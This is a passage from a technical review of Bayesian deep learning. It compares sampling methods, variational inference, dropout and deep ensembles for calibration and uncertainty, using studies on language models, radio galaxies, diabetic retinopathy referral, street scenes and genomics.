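Extra units also make the chain less likely to get stuck in ReLU networks, where the gradient vanishes if every hidden unit outputs zero. For a positive input and weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, all $M$ hidden units output zero with probability $2^{-M}$, which is 25% with two units and 0.0015% with 16.

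Single weights in these results look like draws from the prior, as they do in the wide mean-field networks whose predictions are unaffected by the data. In the sampled networks, however, the weights kept strong correlations, and Kobialka and colleagues saw no sign that the predictions were unaffected by the data. A weight can look unconstrained on its own even when the data determine its combination with other weights.

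On one regression task and one image task, the LPPD stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains. Kobialka and colleagues take this as a sign that sampling can recover an approximate posterior in practice. But all their chains started from trained networks, so the test shows only that more chains of the same kind add little, and it would miss any region that ordinary training never reaches.

### Language models

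Sommer and colleagues also sampled a small language model with 10.8 million weights, trained to predict the next character in a modernised Shakespeare text. The score is perplexity, the exponential of the NLL, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing between four equally likely characters. The four-member deep ensembles had perplexities between 4.42 and 4.50. The table shows ensembles of four chains at different initial step sizes.

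| Step size | SGHMC | pSMILE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 4.37 | 4.35 |
| 0.00002 | 4.34 | 4.35 |
| 0.0002 | 4.26 | 4.30 |
| 0.002 | 10.90 | 4.45 |

Both samplers improved on the ensembles at most settings. SGHMC had the best single result, but it failed at the largest step size, where pSMILE remained usable. Sommer and colleagues present this robustness as the main advantage of their method. The vision transformer results suggest that the robustness does not extend to every model, since pSMILE did badly there at a step size only a third larger than its best one.

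Full sampling is impractical for models with billions of weights, so researchers apply Bayesian methods to a small part of the model. Low-rank adapters are a common choice. Fine-tuning with an adapter keeps a large weight matrix $W$ fixed, adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only $A$ and $B$. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The Bayesian version puts a distribution only over $A$ and $B$, so its uncertainty covers what the model learned in fine-tuning but not what it learned before.

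Many pairs of adapter matrices $B$ and $A$ are equivalent, because replacing $B$ with $BR$ and $A$ with $R^{-1}A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged for any invertible matrix $R$. The simple network of Kobialka and colleagues is an adapter of rank $M$ for a single weight, so their argument suggests that chains should move more easily between solutions as the rank grows. They did not test adapters, however.

Sommer and Rügamer cite successes in sampling adapters. They also summarise an experiment by Duffield and colleagues, who used SGHMC to sample 218 million of the 8 billion weights of the language model Llama 3. SGHMC was much better than ordinary fine-tuning at recognising text unlike the training data, scoring 0.95 against 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. But its loss on English text was worse, at 4.40 against 4.20. Neither the score nor the loss measures calibration.

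Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that the benefit of Bayesian methods for open-ended text is still unclear, because many continuations of a sentence can be equally good, which makes some uncertainty legitimate. They see a stronger case for these methods when a language model makes a decision that has a right answer, such as sorting medical cases by urgency.

### Has sampling caught up with optimisation?

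Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as training, but that the two stages take roughly the same time once each chain has a good starting point. They also argue that the extra time is worthwhile. On the airfoil data, a deep ensemble needed 35 members to match the LPPD of a single chain, and training those members took longer than running the chain.

The published timings support this only loosely. MILE's sampling stage took 0.95 to 4 times as long as training the ensemble on the six regression datasets. The ratio was 1.1 for ResNet-18, 2.6 for the small language model, and 2 for SMS-UBU on its three main datasets. This is far less time than long HMC runs take, but training and sampling together still take two to five times as long as training the deep ensemble alone.

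Sommer and Rügamer conclude from four experiments that sampling consistently equals or beats optimisation. Two are the pSMILE results above, from a paper they both co-wrote, and the third is the SMS-UBU result for the wide network. In the fourth, on Llama 3, sampling had the higher loss. Both also worked on MILE and on the study by Kobialka and colleagues, so much of the evidence comes from one research group.

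Critics object that no one can tell whether the chains have converged. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network with a realistic amount of computation, but argue that an approximation only needs to be better than the alternatives, and that sampling makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the posterior than VI does. MILE's chains mixed better than those of the no-U-turn sampler, but the convergence diagnostic $\hat R$, computed within each chain, remained well above the usual cutoff of 1.1. Sommer and Rügamer consider such checks uninformative when applied to individual weights and call for better ones.

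Prediction is the larger practical obstacle. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predicting with a sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with an ordinary one, even after spreading the work over ten processor cores. At four bytes per weight, the 800 copies of ResNet-18 in the pSMILE experiment also take up about 36 gigabytes of storage. Sommer and Rügamer recommend keeping the samples on disk and compressing them into a smaller set of networks for prediction. This smaller set would be a further approximation, so its accuracy and calibration could differ from those of the full collection.

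## Studies in astronomy, medicine, driving and biology

Most of the comparisons so far used benchmark images with plentiful, clean labels. Scientific and clinical data are usually harder to work with. Labels can be scarce because an expert has to provide each one, some are wrong, and the telescope or camera may change after training. Five studies compare Bayesian methods under such conditions, and their rankings conflict, in one case on the same eye photographs.

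### Radio galaxies

Jets from the black hole at the centre of some galaxies form huge lobes that radio telescopes can detect. Since 1974 astronomers have divided these galaxies into two types, one brightest near the centre and one brightest at the outer edges. Mohan and Scaife trained a network of 232,444 weights to tell the types apart. They kept only images whose labels the human classifiers had marked as confident, which left 584 for training (about 400 weights per image), 145 for validation and 104 for testing. They compared HMC, VI, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and a Laplace approximation restricted to the last layer. They ran HMC and VI with and without data augmentation by random rotation, and the other methods only with it.

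They measured calibration by the uncertainty calibration error (UCE), which compares error with entropy instead of accuracy with confidence. In its usual form, each prediction has a normalised entropy

$$u_i=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_k p_{ik}\log p_{ik},$$

which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for an even split between the classes. With predictions grouped into bins by $u_i$,

$$\mathrm{UCE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl|\mathrm{err}(B_m)-\mathrm{unc}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

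where err is the share of wrong predictions in the bin and unc is their average entropy. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the published values must be percentages.

| Method | Error | Galaxies wrong, of 104 | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 4.16% | 4.3 | 14.76 ± 0.95 |
| HMC, no augmentation | 6.24% | 6.5 | 12.65 ± 0.01 |
| VI | 3.94% | 4.1 | 12.77 ± 6.11 |
| VI, no augmentation | 3.84% | 4.0 | 12.32 ± 6.36 |
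| Last-layer Laplace | 8.85% | 9.2 | 23.84 ± 3.54 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.88% | 8.2 | 25.75 ± 4.44 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 7.69% | 8.0 | 24.41 |
| Best single network | 5.76% | 6.0 | not reported |

In Mohan and Scaife's experiments, VI without augmentation had both the lowest average error and the lowest average UCE. These averages do not support their conclusion that predictive performance and calibration trade off to some degree, which they base on VI being the most accurate method and HMC without augmentation the best calibrated. The UCE of VI without augmentation varied so much between runs that its average over ten runs has a standard error of about 2, so the data cannot show whether it or HMC was better calibrated. The advantage of HMC was consistency, since a user who trains VI once could get a much higher UCE than the average.

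The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the methods. The widest gap in the table is about five galaxies, and the two HMC runs differ by two. If two equally good methods disagreed on five galaxies, one or the other would be right on all five in one of every 16 such cases.

Only the two HMC runs look like a trade-off, since augmentation lowered the error by 2.08 points and raised the UCE by 2.11. These changes are nearly equal, which suggests that the UCE rose only because the error fell. If entropy exceeds the error rate in every bin, the UCE is the average entropy minus the error rate. The average entropy would then be 12.65 + 6.24 = 18.89 without augmentation and 14.76 + 4.16 = 18.92 with it. In that case, the model with augmentation classified two more galaxies correctly with almost the same average uncertainty.

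The UCE also differs from calibration as the other sections define it. A two-class model that is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, but its normalised entropy is 0.47 and its error rate is 0.10, so its UCE is 0.37. A model that is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.987 is overconfident but has a UCE of zero. The high values for dropout and the ensemble may therefore reflect less confident predictions rather than miscalibrated probabilities.

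Two further choices favoured VI. First, Mohan and Scaife cooled its posterior to a temperature of 0.01, which it needed to predict well. Cooling makes predictions more confident, which lowers the UCE whenever entropy exceeds error. HMC needed no cooling. Rotations barely affected VI's need for it, so augmentation does not explain this cold posterior, though it explains many of those on benchmark images. Second, they computed the UCE of every method except the ensemble from only the samples inside a 64% credible interval, which drops the most extreme predictions. The ensemble's UCE uses all ten members. This difference does not affect the comparison of VI with dropout and the Laplace approximation, where the gap of more than ten points exceeds the variation between runs.

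Mohan and Scaife also tested whether the models could distinguish unfamiliar inputs from the test set, using an energy score, $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is higher when all the logits are low. The unfamiliar inputs were 104 optical images of galaxies and 117 images of radio galaxies of the two known types from a newer telescope. HMC and VI separated the optical images from the test set well, while the scores of the other methods overlapped heavily. Only HMC also clearly separated the newer radio images. These judgements are based on histograms of the scores from one trained model per method.

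### Referring uncertain eye scans to a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and specialists grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative) on photographs of the eye. A screening program could let a model decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a doctor. Researchers simulate this by ranking the test images by the entropy of the averaged prediction, removing the most uncertain share, and scoring the model on the rest. With two classes, ranking by entropy is the same as ranking by confidence, so using one fitted temperature to make all the averaged predictions more confident would not change which patients are referred. Referral tests whether the model is more uncertain about the images it gets wrong, which is closer to refinement than to calibration.

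Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, trained networks of about 2.5 million weights to detect moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy. They used 35,126 American photographs and held out a fifth for validation. Because VI stores two numbers per weight, they gave it a narrower network to stay within the same budget. They trained nine models per method and also tested all of them on photographs from India, taken with different equipment. The table adds the share of all mistakes that reaches the doctor, calculated from the published accuracies.

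| Method | Accuracy, US | After referring half | Mistakes referred | Accuracy, India | After referring half | Mistakes referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 84.2% | 86.1% | 56% | 76.5% | 77.5% | 52% |
| Mean-field VI | 84.3% | 88.1% | 62% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 59% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 89.9% | 67% | 78.8% | 84.3% | 63% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5% | 91.3% | 72% | 78.6% | 84.1% | 63% |
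| Ensemble of dropout models | 85.3% | 92.4% | 74% | 79.4% | 87.1% | 69% |

Referring half the patients at random would catch half the mistakes on average. The methods were about equally accurate on the full American test set, so almost all of the difference between them after referral comes from their uncertainty estimates. The comparison between dropout and the single network is especially clean because Filos and colleagues used the same trained weights for both and only switched the random deletion on or off at test time. Accuracy on the full set is a weak measure because about 81% of the American eyes were healthy, so a program that called every eye healthy would score nearly as well as the networks. Filos and colleagues did not report a calibration error.

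In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) extended the study with ResNet-50, which has about ten times as many weights. For each method, they tried at least 32 settings and trained six models with the best setting. They used three members per ensemble and five samples per stochastic network. The methods include function-space VI, which defines the prior in terms of the network's outputs and here makes only the last layer random.

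| Method | Accuracy, US | ECE | After referring half | Accuracy, India | ECE | After referring half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 88.6% | 0.10 | 95.9% | 86.2% | 0.13 | 87.6% |
| Mean-field VI | 85.7% | 0.11 | 94.5% | 84.1% | 0.13 | 92.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 0.03 | 97.4% | 86.8% | 0.09 | 88.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 0.06 | 97.2% | 87.5% | 0.08 | 92.4% |
| Ensemble of VI models | 87.8% | 0.06 | 95.4% | 87.0% | 0.06 | 93.7% |
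| Ensemble of function-space VI models | 90.6% | 0.03 | 97.1% | 88.9% | 0.07 | 91.1% |
| Ensemble of dropout models | 91.6% | 0.02 | 97.8% | 87.6% | 0.09 | 88.0% |

On the American photographs, the ensemble of dropout models was best in all three columns, so accuracy and calibration did not conflict. The order changed on the Indian photographs. Out of 1,000 Indian patients, dropout would misjudge 132, and 60 of those mistakes would remain after doctors had taken the 500 most uncertain cases. Mean-field VI would misjudge 159, but only 40 mistakes would remain. Dropout was more accurate and had a lower ECE than VI, but it assigned low uncertainty to many of its mistakes. A clinic that planned to refer uncertain cases to doctors would therefore have chosen the worse of these two methods if it had relied on either accuracy or ECE.

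Most of the methods did even worse by another measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a diseased eye gets a higher score than a healthy one. When doctors took the 70% most uncertain Indian cases, the AUC of dropout on the remaining patients fell from 94.0% to 65.3%, while that of the VI ensemble rose slightly, from 93.2% to 94.2%. Without referral, every method had a higher AUC on the Indian photographs than on the American ones, and nearly all met the British health service's minimum for automated screening, so a team that checked only the standard ROC curve would have missed the problem.

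Band and colleagues also trained models on data with no severe cases and tested them on 3,524 eyes with severe disease. Because every test eye is diseased, accuracy is the share the model detected. Dropout detected 86.4% with an ECE of 0.06, while a single network detected 74.4% with an ECE of 0.23. A deep ensemble detected about the same share as the single network (74.5%) but had a lower ECE of 0.15. Mean-field VI detected 71.5%.

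The log-likelihoods show larger problems than the ECEs. A forecaster who gave every American patient the overall disease rate of 19.2% would have an NLL of 0.49. The single network (1.27), mean-field VI (0.91) and the deep ensemble (0.60) all did worse than this, and only dropout (0.29) did better. The training loss may explain some of this. Both studies weighted the rarer diseased eyes more heavily so that each class counted equally, and under this weighting the best output for a patient of average risk is 0.50 instead of about 0.20. Adding a fitted offset to the logits can correct this shift, but temperature scaling cannot.

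The two studies rank VI and dropout differently on the same Indian photographs. After half the cases were referred to doctors, dropout scored three points higher than VI in Filos and colleagues' study and four points lower in Band and colleagues' study. The studies used different networks, image processing and VI methods. Band and colleagues weakened the KL penalty and let the prior's mean follow the fitted mean, so the penalty restrained only the standard deviations. Their results also depended on the tuning data. When they used 733 Indian validation images to help choose settings, but not for training, one VI variant's accuracy on the Indian test set rose from 71.8% to 85.4%.

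Both retinopathy test sets are much larger than the set of 600 chest X-rays on which Paulin and colleagues tested SMS-UBU, so few of these gaps are due to chance. In the Indian set of 2,929 images, one percentage point of accuracy is about 29 images.

### Street scenes and depth

A car's cameras record weather, light and streets that its training data do not cover. To imitate this, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön trained networks only on computer-generated scenes and tested them on real ones. Their paper, *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, compares deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on two tasks. In segmentation, the network assigns each pixel of a street scene to one of 19 classes, such as road or car. In depth completion, it estimates the distance at every pixel from a camera image and a few laser distance measurements.

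The change from synthetic to real images greatly reduced segmentation quality. The same network scored 76% on mean intersection over union after training on real street scenes, but only in the low forties after training on synthetic ones. This metric divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by their combined area and averages over classes.

They varied the number of averaged networks or dropout passes, $M$, from 1 to 16 in segmentation and from 1 to 32 in depth completion. To test whether uncertainty identifies the errors, they removed pixels from most to least uncertain, as in referral, tracked the error on the rest, and compared the result with removing pixels in order of true error. A model can pass this test perfectly while consistently understating its uncertainty, so they measured calibration separately. In segmentation they used ECE with ten bins. In depth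 completion they built prediction intervals at 100 levels and averaged the gap between stated and actual coverage.

In segmentation, both methods improved on every measure as $M$ increased, and the ensemble generally improved faster. The ensemble's ECE dropped sharply and then levelled off as its predictions went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Dropout's calibration stopped improving while its predictions were still somewhat overconfident. A likely reason is that separately trained networks disagree more than networks made by randomly dropping units from a single network, so averaging their predictions lowers confidence further.

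In depth completion, the ensemble's calibration improved with $M$, while dropout's got steadily worse. One possible reason is that the variance of an averaged forecast includes the spread between the samples, which grows with $M$ on average. The added variance improves calibration when a model's intervals are too narrow and worsens it when they are already too wide. Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that ensembling should be the default, but note that dropout has many settings and that careful tuning might close the gap on a single task. At equal $M$, the two methods require the same computation at test time but not in training.

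They also compared both methods with HMC on two small problems, a noisy sine curve and a two-class problem with two inputs. For up to 256 samples, the ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than those of dropout, SGLD or SGHMC. On CIFAR-10, however, Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles and SGLD were about equally close to HMC.

### Protein binding and cell types

In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) tried to limit the effect of accuracy on the comparison by training mean-field VI, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten networks to similar accuracy on each task. They repeated everything with five random seeds. VI needed far longer training, and its accuracy still fell well short in some runs. On one task where a sequence can have several labels, one VI run reached 65% and the other four reached 92% to 95%.

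One task used 12,000 artificial DNA sequences, each containing the binding pattern of one of six proteins. To simulate label noise, the researchers swapped the training labels of two proteins for half of their sequences. No method can then tell those two apart, so the best possible accuracy on clean test data is $(4+2\times0.5)/6=83\%$. Another task used real RNA sequences that bind to one of three proteins. In the third task, the models identified four types of bone marrow cell from gene activity. A network trained beforehand had compressed each cell's measurements to 20 numbers, and the researchers applied the Bayesian methods only to a small classifier that took those numbers as input.

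| Task | Accuracy of the three methods | ECE, dropout | ECE, VI | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, clean labels | 93–95% | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| DNA, swapped labels | 76–79% | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| RNA, equal classes | 96–97% | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| RNA, unequal classes | 97% | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Cells, equal classes | 99% | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.237 |
| Cells, unequal classes | 96–98% | 0.128 | 0.011 | 0.188 |

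On the sequence tasks, the methods were about equally well calibrated. The RNA test set has only 574 sequences, so a perfectly calibrated model that is right 97% of the time would show an ECE of about 0.006 by chance, even if all its predictions fell in one bin. Gaps of a few thousandths are therefore indistinguishable from noise. Swapped labels raised every ECE and made all three methods overconfident. The ensemble did best there, but its lead is about the size of the variation between seeds.

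On the cell data, the ensemble was 99% accurate with an average confidence of 0.75. Saran and colleagues attribute this to members that disagree on cells they all classify correctly. That cannot be the whole cause, because when all members choose the same class, the ensemble's confidence equals their average confidence, so the individual networks must already have been underconfident. The classifier has only a few hundred weights and about 11,000 training cells, so its weights should be well determined. The low confidence probably comes from how the members were trained, perhaps from stopping early. A single fitted temperature would correct most of it.

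The spread of dropout's predictions depended heavily on its settings. With the same trained networks on clean DNA data, the median standard deviation of the predicted probability was 0.00002 when only the last dropout layer was active at test time and 0.16 when all layers were active at a rate of 50%. Accuracy changed little, from 95.0% to 94.4%. This supports Osband's objection that dropout's spread reflects the network and the dropout rate more than it reflects the evidence.

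Saran and colleagues favour VI, but for reasons other than calibration. They tested whether the standard deviation across samples rises where the training data are poor. When they cut one cell type from 2,673 training cells to 587, VI's median uncertainty about that type rose about 50-fold, the ensemble's rose about twofold, and dropout's did not rise. On the RNA task, unequal classes made the ensemble more confident about all three proteins, including the one that had gained no data.

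They also applied the RNA models to eight coronavirus genomes, which have no binding labels. They flagged a stretch of virus sequence if its uncertainty was higher than for 95% of human sequences. Dropout flagged 41% of the stretches, VI 35% and the ensemble 26%.

Saran and colleagues then used VI's uncertainty to filter predictions for 27 proteins. Keeping the 65% of predictions with low uncertainty raised the average precision, a score that summarises how many of the top-ranked predictions are right, from 0.20 to 0.22. Keeping only the most certain 10% raised it to 0.36. The filter kept 68% of the true examples of the five most common proteins and 57% of those of the five rarest. Similarly, a referral rule in a clinic could send patients with rare conditions to a doctor more often. That is useful if doctors have time to see them, but if the program discards uncertain predictions instead,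 it would miss more of these patients.

### Why the rankings differ between fields

The amount of data may explain why the studies rank the methods differently. VI and HMC did best on 584 radio galaxies, while dropout and ensembles beat mean-field VI on 35,000 American eye photographs. This agrees with the robot-arm data of Zhan and colleagues, where dropout and VI lost their lead over the ensemble as the training set grew. But the astronomy and retinopathy studies also differ in the network, the tuning and the calibration measure, and VI was also the best calibrated method on the cell data, where the network was tiny but examples were plentiful. A simpler explanation that covers these cases is that mean-field VI works well on small networks and becomes hard to train on large ones. The two retinopathy studies are consistent with this, since VI matched the other methods' accuracy in a network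 of 2.5 million weights but fell five points behind dropout in one about ten times larger.

In the one controlled test, with swapped DNA labels, label noise clearly affected calibration but had little effect on the ranking of the methods. Filtering out label noise may matter more. The radio-galaxy dataset contains only confidently labelled images. Such curation is one proposed cause of cold posteriors, though HMC needed no cooling on the same images.

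Distribution shift changed the ranking of the methods most. Dropout was the best single model on American eyes but chose which Indian patients to refer little better than chance, while an ensemble kept most of its advantage on both groups. The ensemble also handled the shift in street scenes better than dropout. The ranking depended on the kind of shift, though. Dropout was by far the best method when the disease was more severe than in training and the camera and population stayed the same.

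The cell data do not fit the explanation that Seligmann and colleagues suspected for their text models, that ensemble members starting from the same pretrained weights may end up alike. In the cell data, the pretrained part was frozen, the members of each ensemble started from different random weights, and the ensemble's problem was too little confidence, not too little disagreement. When a small classifier is placed on top of a frozen network, the Bayesian method also captures only the classifier's uncertainty. If the compressed representation has lost the difference between two kinds of cell, none of the three methods can detect that loss.
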